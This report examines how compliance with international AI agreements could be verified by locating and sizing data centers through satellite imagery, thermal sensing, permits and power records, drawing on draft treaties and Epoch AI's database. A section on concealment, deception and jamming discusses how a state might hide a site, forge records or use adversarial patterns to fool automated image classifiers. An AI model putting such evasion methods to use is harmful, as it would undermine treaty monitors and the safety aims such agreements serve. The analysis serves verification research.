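# Hiding AI Data Centers from Satellites and Other Monitors: AI-Enabled Deception and the Verification of AI Agreements

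## What an AI agreement would limit and how outsiders could check it

In arms control, verification means finding out whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Verifying an agreement on artificial intelligence would mostly concern data centers, the large buildings full of specialized chips on which companies and governments train and run AI models. States that promised to limit AI development would want to know how many data centers the other side has, what it does in them, and whether it has any it has not disclosed. They would have to learn part of this from a distance. The state under observation could resist by hiding a site, supplying false evidence about it, or interfering with the sensors. AI could help it do some of this, and could also help the monitors.

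No such agreement exists. Researchers have learned about the problem from draft treaties, observations of data centers that nobody is trying to hide, laboratory experiments, wars, smuggling cases, and older arms control treaties.

### What the proposals would limit

The drafts mostly use computation as their measure. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single piece of arithmetic. The total FLOP in a training run measures how much calculation went into a model, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a set of chips can work.

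One of the most detailed drafts is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that regards superintelligent AI as an extinction risk. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. The ban is strict enough to cover a run the size of the one for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 chips) outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running nonstop at the chip's peak speed, roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, they would need about a year to reach the training limit.

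Other drafts are looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found numerical thresholds in four: the one above and those of Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre. The chip counts in the table are calculated from the speed limits using Epoch AI's figure for the H100.

| Proposal | Ban on training above | License or monitoring above | Limit on hardware |
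|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 5,000 H100s), license above 10¹⁷ (about 50) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | ban above 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 50,000 H100s), license above 10¹⁸ (about 500) |

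The threshold determines what a monitor has to look for. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, running at half its theoretical speed, would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over a day but would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷.

A fixed computing threshold would also become less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. A limit meant to hold capability constant would have to fall just as fast, and after four years monitors would be looking for clusters about one-eightieth of the original size. The draft therefore also restricts some research on algorithms. Monitors would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance with that restriction, because satellites cannot observe such research.

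### Why the proposals rest on hardware

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the properties that make computing power convenient to control. Advanced AI needs a lot of it, and the amount used in training has doubled about every six months for a decade. Its owner can withhold it, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Inspectors can measure it. It also takes up space and uses electricity. Running 10,000 H100-equivalents draws roughly 10 megawatts, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* compares the power use of a one-gigawatt site to that of around a million American homes.

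AI chip production is much easier to monitor than the world's software because only a few firms can make the chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

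Inspecting the AI models themselves would be more direct, but the methods for it are immature. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that existing arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm independently, and that no comparable method yet shows what harm an AI system might do. Chips can be physically counted, but the count is only a proxy for that harm. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even perfect proof that a model stayed under a set number of operations would not show that the model is safe.

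Distributed training somewhat weakens the case for monitoring hardware. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that several modest data centers, of perhaps 5,000 chips each, might carry out one large training run together. A treaty that covered only the largest data centers could miss these smaller ones.

### The three tasks of verification

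Koopmanschap and Barten divide the job into three tasks, and most of the literature divides it in a similar way.

- **Finding undeclared facilities.** Monitors look for data centers that a party has not reported and that nobody is monitoring.
- **Tracking new chips.** Monitors follow each chip from the factory to a monitored site, so that none disappears on the way.
- **Checking declared chips.** Monitors make sure that hardware they already know about does no forbidden work.

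Only the search for undeclared facilities relies heavily on remote sensing, the observation of a place from a distance. To track new chips, monitors would mainly use factory inspections, sales records and a register of their locations. To monitor declared chips, they would use inspectors, cameras, power meters and devices in or beside the chips. Satellites could still help, for instance by showing a new wing at a declared site, but they cannot show what a chip is computing.

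Researchers disagree about how much verification should rely on searching for secret data centers. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips, because the supply chain is narrow and covert sites may be hard to find. Baker and colleagues count satellite images among the less robust supplements to their main methods. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect the search to fail before the other two tasks do as thresholds are lowered, yet they conclude that successful verification depends on it. Without the search, a treaty would cover only the computing power that its parties disclose.

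The disagreement is mostly about chips that already exist. If tracking worked perfectly from the day a treaty began, no new chip could reach a hidden site, but someone would still have to find the chips sold earlier. The danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, as Scher and colleagues argue, so it does not shrink merely because newer chips come to outnumber them.

### The sensors

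A state can do some of this monitoring without the other side's permission or help, using its own satellites and other sensors, which are known as national technical means. The first few nuclear arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied on these alone for verification, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) extends the term to cover customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Inspections, however, require the inspected state to let the inspectors in.

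**Visible-light imaging** produces images much like photographs taken from above. It can show cooling units, backup generators and electrical substations, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse, and is particularly good for tracking construction. It cannot show what is inside a building, and cloud or smoke blocks it, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains.

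**Thermal infrared** sensors record heat day and night. Nearly all the electricity a data center uses leaves it as heat, so a warm roof or a hot row of chillers suggests that the machines inside are running, though it doesn't show what they are running.

**Radar** satellites, which usually use synthetic aperture radar (SAR), send out microwaves and record the echo, so they work in darkness and through cloud. Their speckled grey images are harder to interpret than photographs, as the trade outlet Sensors and Systems notes.

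**Signals intelligence**, the interception of communications and other electronic emissions, is of limited use for detecting a training run because the run's distinctive traffic passes between chips inside the building. Koopmanschap and Barten judge external traffic, such as data downloads, to be a weak clue that a careful operator could remove.

**Power records** can reveal a customer whose demand stays high and flat around the clock, unlike that of shops and offices, which follows the working day. But smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also have flat demand. Monitors also need the utility's cooperation or a spy to get the records, and a site that generates its own electricity may not appear in them.

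A satellite system's capability depends on its resolution, the length of ground that one pixel covers, and its revisit time, the interval between opportunities to photograph the same place. Europe's free Sentinel-2 images have 10-meter pixels and come about every five days at the equator, according to New Space Economy. A building for 10,000 H100-equivalents might cover 2,000 square meters, or 20 such pixels, which is enough to notice that something has replaced a field. At 30 centimeters, the same building fills more than 22,000 pixels, and Epoch AI uses such images to count the fans on cooling units. Thermal images are coarser. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, has 3.5-meter pixels, so the same building would fill about 160 of them.

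Watching a known site by satellite costs much less than searching a country for an unknown one. SkyWatch's *EarthCache X*, a catalog of commercial imagery, has listed one fleet that offers images of the same place roughly seven times a day, at a resolution of about one meter. But someone has to choose where to point the satellites. The Federation of American Scientists puts commercial prices between roughly $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so imaging a million square kilometers once would cost at least about $15 million. Governments with their own satellites do not pay by the image, but they also have to choose where to look.

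### Concealment, deception and jamming

Concealment removes or weakens a facility's signature, which is any observable trace that monitors could use to recognize it. A data center on the seabed, for example, would release its heat into the water instead of through visible cooling towers. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds this technically feasible for training runs on 100,000 H100-equivalents, but only under demanding conditions, chiefly because large runs currently need so much hands-on repair. Satellite images would probably show the site clearly during construction but poorly once it was finished. Monitors could then watch for maintenance work or listen with underwater microphones.

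Deception misleads a monitor with false evidence. For example, a state might report a working data center as an aluminum smelter and invent production records to support the claim. The monitor would see the building and its power lines but draw the wrong conclusion. The remedy is to look for other things a smelter would need, such as regular shipments of ore products in and metal out.

Jamming overwhelms a sensor or receiver with interference. For example, a transmitter near a data center might spoil a radar satellite's image of it. The monitor loses the image but will often learn that someone interfered deliberately, and can return with a different kind of sensor. Spoofing feeds a receiver a false signal, so its effect is closer to deception. Some proposals would have chips report their own location, but Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted such a chip's secret key could make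 the chip appear to be somewhere else.

AI helps with some of these methods more than others. It makes false information easy to produce, including forged images, plausible permits, and years of consistent-looking records. It can also compute adversarial patterns, which cause image-recognition software to miss or misclassify an object. According to Baker and colleagues, detecting code and data designed to fool checks on declared training is an unsolved research problem. AI is less useful for hiding physical evidence. It might help engineers plan a tunnel, but they would still have to dispose of the excavated rock and 10 megawatts of heat.

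AI appeals to monitors mainly because it is fast. Wasil and colleagues describe machine-learning methods from nuclear non-proliferation that sort satellite images automatically, and the radar company Iceye has partnered with Safran.AI to do the same for aircraft and ships. Epoch AI uses AI tools to search local permit databases for data centers. Automatic detection of data centers is less advanced; the Federation of American Scientists calls it "primarily conceptual", although Joshua Clymer built a small prototype in 2025. Automation also creates a weakness, because if software selects which images human analysts see, a hider needs to fool only the software.

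### Where diplomacy stands

As of late 2026, there are no binding limits on AI development to verify, only calls for an international framework. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on November 23, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The suggested starting point was safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on "common methods to evaluate and verify risks", in the words of Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). These proposals do not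 include a cap on computing power or a right to look for hidden data centers.

The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. An agreement that President Trump reached with a group of executives in September relies mainly on self-regulation.

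Estimates of how soon a strict treaty could be verified vary widely. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, rules on data centers could be verifiable within a few years if governments make a serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that expert opinion on checks built into the hardware and strong enough for rival states ranged from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Scher and Thiergart think most of the methods they survey need years of research, but physical inspections could begin immediately. A treaty concluded on Guterres's timetable would therefore depend at first on inspectors, intelligence agencies and satellites.

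## What satellites already reveal about AI data centers

Most public knowledge about watching AI data centers from above comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a database of them. It covers 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, which is the power the computing equipment can draw. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. Few of the owners were hiding anything, and many announced their sites, applied for permits and discussed progress in public. The database is therefore much better evidence of how much an observer can learn about a known site than of how easily an observer could find a secret one.

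### From a news story to a chip count

Epoch AI usually learns of a data center from company announcements, news stories, other databases or social media posts, and turns to images once it has a rough location. For example, its researchers learned from The New York Times about Amazon data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. Knowing the county and the company, they searched Google Earth, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. They also find some data centers by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites. When images aren't enough to locate a data center, permits or other documents often give an address.

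A big flat roof identifies a data center only when it comes with cooling units, backup generators and a substation. A similar building surrounded only by trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The clues vary by country. Chinese substations are often inside a building, with only the outgoing cables visible, and operators in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates may also put substations indoors.

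The next step is to date the construction. Free Sentinel-2 images are coarse but frequent, and show roughly when bulldozers cleared the land and when the roofs went on. Sharper commercial images, which cost more, fill in the details. Epoch AI's entry for Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, lists just five high-resolution images. Images taken during construction may also show foundations that the roof later hides, which can reveal how many rows of computer racks the hall will hold.

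Researchers then count the cooling units and their fans in the sharpest images. Because the electricity ends up as heat, the size of the cooling plant indicates the size of the load. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas convert the result into power:

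IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. The institute assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others. The cooling overhead, which is smaller than the PUE, accounts for the heat from lighting and power supplies that the cooling plant must also remove.

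One building at the Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model puts their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, or about 212 megawatts using standard industry conversions. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the computers inside could draw between 175 and 210 megawatts.

The last step, from power to chips, uses no images. If the owner has not disclosed the chip type, Epoch AI infers it from separate estimates of which chips the company had bought by then, allowing three months between sale and installation. The number of chips is the IT power divided by the power of one chip and by an overhead factor for the rest of the server and the network. For chips not made by Nvidia, that factor is 1.74, so a building with 100 megawatts of IT power would hold about 57,000 such chips if each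 drew 1,000 watts. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed relative to an H100 gives the site's capacity in H100-equivalents.

When the database opened in November 2025, it held 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing power. By December 3, 2026, the institute estimated that the database covered 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

### How accurate the estimates are

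Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity of two sites, and the model's predictions were almost exactly right for both. For sites with other kinds of reference values, such as estimates based on a known number of chips, the model's figures were between 77% and 118% of the reference. That range somewhat understates the model's error, because the researchers had tuned the model on the same reference data after finding larger errors. More generally, they estimate that 80% of their IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. In theory an error could reach a factor of two, since the same cooling unit removes more or less heat depending on how the operator runs it.

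For a site estimated at 100 megawatts, an error of up to a factor of 1.4 means the true figure could be anywhere from about 71 to 140 megawatts, and one estimate in five would be further off than that. Another 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 10 megawatts, which is well within that margin of error. Fan counts can therefore show that a declared site is roughly as large as its owner reports, but they cannot confirm how many chips it holds, let alone to within the 16 H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored.

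The worst mistakes come from misidentifying equipment. When the researchers first applied their cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 gigawatts, an implausible figure for a building of that size. The units were actually air-cooled condensers, which need a different model. Amazon's standard data center, which can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, is even harder to assess because it has no obvious fans outside. Amazon did not intend the design to deceive anyone. Epoch AI expects such buildings to become less practical as chips are packed more densely and give off more heat per square meter.

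Other records help catch errors like these. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the researchers had six sources on power, including reports of its capacity and their own cooling and chip models. These gave results from 139 to 190 megawatts, and the researchers settled on 147. American companies also usually need air quality permits for diesel generators, and these permits list the number of generators and the power each supplies. The generators' total capacity often matches the site's peak load, though less reliably at the largest new sites.

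### Ajman and Colossus

The Federation of American Scientists compared satellite images with company statements about two data centers. One is in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where Khazna Data Centers announced a 100-megawatt site in October 2024. The company said it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement supports this, showing the outline of the site and a dark strip of disturbed earth.

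On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. A photograph from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and later images show that part of the eastern end was still bare foundation in August. The later images leave little doubt that the report was wrong, although the Federation allows that Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". Images also made the opening date look unrealistic. The company had first promised to open by the third quarter of 2025, then moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

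An earlier image of Ajman is more relevant to a search for secret sites. In May 2024, five months before the announcement, the site contained some temporary storage units and two fenced construction yards. An analyst could not have told from these that a data center would be built there.

The other case is Colossus, the data center in Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's company xAI built to train its models. According to the Federation, permits offered to xAI in 2024 covered 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from an airplane in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and in July it won approval for 15 permanent turbines. A satellite image from October showed 12 turbines.

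The Federation points out that a satellite could have counted the turbines too, because their tall cylindrical exhaust stacks distinguish them from backup generators, which look like plain rectangular boxes. But someone had to suspect a violation and commission the flight. Under a treaty, a foreign government could not simply charter a plane, because, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, aerial surveillance requires access to the other state's airspace, which that state can refuse.

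Estimating the power of Colossus was harder. The site uses both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, and calculations based on them gave roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published expectation of 300. Information from the local utility narrowed this range considerably. The utility had published a satellite image marking a small existing substation and a planned 150-megawatt one. The analyst saw a third substation about as large as the planned one and inferred that it would also supply about 150 megawatts, which the utility's announcements confirmed.

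### What heat adds

Cooling equipment shows how much power a data center could use, but not how much it is using, which Epoch AI finds typically averages 60 to 80% of capacity. A new building may have all its fans in place and no working computers. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, by the monitoring company SynMax, describes a drone flight over a 50-megawatt unit of the Vineland data center that had reportedly started up in October 2025. Cooling equipment covered the roof, but all of it was cold, so SynMax concluded that the unit was not yet running. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring and chose the example itself.

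Satellites can detect the same heat, though those with free data detect it only faintly. In an investigation the Pulitzer Center published in 2026, journalists at Amenaza Roboto in Uruguay studied a 12-megawatt data center in the city of Pando. They used 25 years of measurements from Landsat, an American government satellite program whose thermal sensor has 100-meter pixels. With a statistical model, they compared the site before construction (2000 to 2013) and in operation (2017 to 2025), using a nearby post office depot and a textile warehouse as controls.

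The site became 2.1°C warmer relative to its surroundings. About 0.2°C of this was a background trend. Most of the rest came from replacing vegetation with a building, a parking lot and pavement, and only 0.32°C came from running the data center. The model used 32,861 temperature readings, and the journalists put the probability of a chance result below one in a billion.

They also found that the extra warmth stayed nearly constant out to 150 meters, but fell steadily with distance around the two control buildings. They attribute this to hot air from the cooling units spreading over the neighborhood. Landsat passes at about 10:30 in the morning, and one of the center's four server rooms was empty when the journalists visited, so a busier site at another hour might stand out more.

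The measurement is impressive, but the method would be little help in a search, because the journalists already knew where the building was and when it opened. A search for places that had warmed by two degrees would mostly find newly paved land. Critics raised this objection to a March 2026 preprint by Marinoni and colleagues, which reported average warming of 2°C around data centers. The preprint used a sensor with one-kilometer pixels and did not separate the heat of the machines from the effect of paving the land.

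Commercial thermal images are far sharper. About 800 of their 3.5-meter pixels fit into one 100-meter Landsat pixel, so an analyst can look at individual groups of chillers. The British company SatVu (2025) released such an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu says the heat on the chillers, transformers and electrical yards shows which parts were active and which were dormant. That is plausible, but SatVu did not publish the operator's records with the image, so outsiders cannot check its interpretation.

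The company also presented the image as "near-real-time", but the satellite had most likely taken it in 2023, two years before its release, according to Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. That satellite failed in December 2023, more than two years before its replacement, HotSat-2, was launched. Thick cloud blocks thermal infrared, and a satellite in low orbit sees a given building only when it passes overhead, although SatVu promises continuous oversight regardless of weather in its marketing copy, *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*.

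The Rockdale image also illustrates a more basic limit. Analysts cannot tell a bitcoin mine from an AI data center by heat alone, because both consist of chips, transformers and fans and run hot day and night.

### Teaching software to recognize data centers

People did most of the work described so far by eye, one site at a time. To search a whole country, monitors would want software to pick out candidates. Joshua Clymer's 2025 classifier is an early attempt. Koopmanschap and Barten, who rely on it for their estimate of what satellites can find, report that it recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample. It missed all four sites in the sample below 10 megawatts, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

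Cooling towers usually become economical somewhere above 5 to 10 megawatts. They stand out on a small building because only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings. A one-megawatt data center can instead use air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket.

The perfect score above 10 megawatts is limited evidence because Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many sites it is based on. If Clymer had tested 30 large sites and found all of them, for example, the true miss rate could still be almost 10%. Koopmanschap and Barten also caution that their detection limit depends on this single analysis.

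Their account also omits the false alarm rate, the share of innocent sites that the classifier flags as suspect. For a search, that rate matters as much as the hit rate. If software examined a million large buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, analysts would have to rule out 1,000 innocent buildings, perhaps to find a single hidden data center. At a false alarm rate of 1%, they would have to rule out 10,000.

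Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on coarser images in *Infra-Bench CLS*. They assembled 18,756 sets of free radar and optical images with 10-meter pixels, each centered on a known piece of infrastructure such as an airport, a solar farm or a data center. They trained seven AI models to sort the images by type of infrastructure. To keep the models from memorizing the local landscape, they drew the training and test images from separate blocks of land 200 kilometers wide.

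The best model had an F1 score of 77.6% on data centers. F1 combines the share of real data centers that the model recognized with the share of its "data center" labels that were correct. If the two shares were equal, the model would miss about 22 of every 100 data centers, and about 22 of every 100 "data center" labels would be wrong. Surprisingly, this model had learned from ordinary photographs on the web, yet it beat models built for satellite images. When Guthrie and colleagues cut the training data to 30%, the model lost only about a tenth of its average score across all types of infrastructure, which is encouraging for places where few data centers have been mapped.

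However, the test was easier than a real search. Every image contained infrastructure of a known kind, so the models never had to pick a data center out of thousands of warehouses, shopping centers and empty fields. Guthrie and colleagues also did not test whether a model trained on some continents would work on another. An agreement might need one that does, since most of the well-documented AI data centers are in the United States.

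### What images leave out

In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz questioned how useful satellite images are for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they argued that the type and number of chips at a site, and the power it consumes, are hard to determine from these images. The Federation concedes that the images don't show chips, but replies that they still provide an independent check on construction progress and visible equipment, and can support broad estimates of capacity.

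Work since 2024 supports the Federation on power. Estimates from cooling equipment are rough but usually good enough to tell a 50-megawatt site from a 500-megawatt one. The objection still holds for chips. Among the five largest sites in Epoch AI's database, ranked by IT power, computing capacity is only loosely related to power. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Site | IT power (megawatts) | Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
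|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Meta Prometheus | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

New Carlisle has about a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity, because Amazon uses its own chips there. Newer chips also do more computation per megawatt. Epoch AI expects Google's Omaha site to grow from 237 to 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028, while its computing capacity rises from 199,000 to 904,000 H100-equivalents. Each megawatt would then support 2.7 times as much computation as it does now. Mistaking one generation of chips for another could therefore cause a larger error in estimating computing capacity than miscounting the cooling fans.

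For these sites, the missing information comes from sales figures and the owners. Epoch AI, for example, relied partly on Musk's posts when it judged that 110,000 Nvidia chips were running at Colossus 2, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Even with a good count, Epoch AI often cannot tell which AI company is renting the machines.

### Why known sites are a poor guide to hidden ones

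These methods depend on the owners' openness at nearly every step. Analysts get the location from a news story or an announcement, the generator count from a permit, and the likely type of chip from the company's purchases. A state hiding a data center would withhold all of this, and might also alter the building to disguise or hide its cooling. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably identify even very large data centers from scratch, because the buildings can be too generic. Smaller ones may occupy existing offices or factories and have no distinctive features.

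The accuracy figures have a similar bias. Epoch AI can check its power estimates only at sites it has found and has other evidence about. Those are mostly conventional American buildings with commercial cooling equipment, the kind the model was built for. The error rate for undiscovered sites is unknown. The institute's 46% coverage is also not a detection rate, because much of the remaining computing power is probably in ordinary data centers that the researchers have not yet cataloged. They give priority to the largest sites and mostly leave out those that opened before 2024.

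In a fairer test, analysts would search a region without knowing where its data centers were, and some of the sites would need to be disguised. The test would count both the data centers they missed and the other buildings they wrongly flagged.

But the public record may understate what monitors could do, because Epoch AI works with commercial images and public documents, while governments have their own satellites, intercepted communications and informants. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller facilities than open research can.

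## Estimates of how large a hidden data center could be

Researchers have no field tests on disguised sites, so they estimate from engineering how much computing power a state could hide. They start with the electricity a given number of chips needs, consider what equipment must deliver it and remove the heat, and then ask how many legitimate buildings have similar equipment. The answer depends heavily on the size of the site.

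### How the signs fade as a site shrinks

Koopmanschap and Barten compared sites of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents, at first assuming that nobody was hiding them. The largest would draw roughly 100 megawatts and resemble the well-known sites that analysts already follow. A site of 10,000 would still stand out because of its cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plant. Some other commercial buildings also have cooling towers, but these are compact rooftop units rather than tall arrays on the ground.

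At 1,000, manufacturers' standard designs use the same air-cooled chillers as hospitals and supermarkets. These chillers are long boxes that sit on the roof or on a concrete pad. At 100, the entire data center fits in a 12-meter container, and its outdoor condensers look like ordinary air conditioning.

| Size (H100-equivalents) | Steady power | Cooling equipment | American commercial buildings with similar equipment | Data centers worldwide above this power |
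|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers on 3% of buildings up to 18,500 square meters | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers on 3% of all buildings, with 19% of floor space | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Small condensers | Packaged air conditioning on 43% of buildings, with 58% of floor space | 10,000 to 30,000 |

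The data center counts come from a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim. They thought their figure for sites above 10 megawatts was probably too low because they lacked data on Chinese and company-owned facilities. They gave no figure for one megawatt, so Koopmanschap and Barten could only give a range.

The difference between 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents looks sharper in the table than in the text of the analysis. At 1,000, a monitor could still rule out most of a city by looking for central chillers, which only 3% of commercial buildings have. But in a country with five million commercial buildings, that would leave 150,000 to check, compared with more than two million at 100 H100-equivalents.

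As chips improve, the same amount of computation will also need less power and cooling. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computation per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need only about one megawatt after five years, and about as much cooling equipment as a supermarket. A treaty that halted chip development would slow this trend, but it would not affect the efficient chips that a state already had.

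### What deliberate hiding changes

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitors could not fully rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents if the facilities were actively concealed, although hiding the larger size would be difficult. The number of chips with no known owner roughly limits how much larger a hidden facility could be.

A site with the computing power of 100,000 H100 chips would be about 7% of the size of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI notes that the world's leading data centers were that large in mid-2024. Running at half its theoretical speed, such a site could reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest training limit in any of the draft treaties, in about eight months with 16-bit arithmetic, or about four months with 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise.

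There is little evidence for either end of this range. The 10,000 figure rests on Clymer's single test of undisguised buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this test shows detection is possible at that size, but doesn't establish the smallest detectable size. Nobody has tested the 100,000 figure, which is their judgment about a subject they describe as under-investigated.

To find a data center, researchers must know where to take the picture as well as how to recognize the site in it. Epoch AI, which gets its leads from news and public records, told 404 Media that some data centers are too obscure for it to find, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing power. Researchers who rely on public information may therefore miss undisguised sites several times larger than those the classifier recognized.

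The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reached a much larger estimate when it considered how much computing power a state could divert in total. In its scenario *Plan A*, the United States and China make a deal. The group estimates that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance that monitors would find the project later. The group says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that its uncertainty is still substantial.

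The two estimates are compatible because one is for a state's total hidden stockpile and the other is for a single site. A stockpile of 1.5 million H100-equivalents would slightly exceed Colossus 2, and neither estimate implies that a state could easily hide that much in one place. Hiding it would take about 15 sites of the largest size that Koopmanschap and Barten consider possible, or 150 sites of their smaller size.

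### Power records and on-site generation

An analyst with a utility's records could pick out the customers with flat, round-the-clock demand within minutes. It is harder to tell which of them are data centers, and which of those data centers contain AI chips.

At 10 megawatts, the look-alikes include chip factories, paper mills, and large hospitals and university campuses, as well as smelters and chemical plants. Cryptocurrency mines are an especially close match. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 in the United States with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They average 75 megawatts each, so a hidden site with tens of thousands of chips would be smaller than the average mine. At one megawatt, the look-alikes also include hotels, cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges. At 100 kilowatts, a data center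 is one of millions of mid-sized electricity customers.

Even a building confirmed to be a data center is usually not used for AI. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data center electricity went to other kinds of computing. A state could therefore put forbidden chips into an existing data center that already has a legitimate reason for its power use. Inspectors would have to go inside to find them, and some of these buildings house classified government networks.

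Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining power records with satellite images, because a site that looks normal in one may stand out in the other. If each method wrongly flagged 1% of a million buildings, and the errors were unrelated, both would wrongly flag only 100 of the same buildings. But the errors are probably related. Koopmanschap and Barten list hospitals and supermarkets both as buildings with chillers like a data center's and as customers with flat loads, and a supermarket's refrigeration helps explain both. The combination should distinguish data centers from offices better than from cold-storage warehouses.

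On-site power generation is becoming common because developers do not want to wait years for a grid connection. It would also keep a data center out of the utility's records. Cleanview, which tracks the American market, counts more than 8.8 gigawatts of permitted engines and turbines from Caterpillar alone. As more data centers generate their own power, a missing grid connection will become weaker evidence that someone is hiding something.

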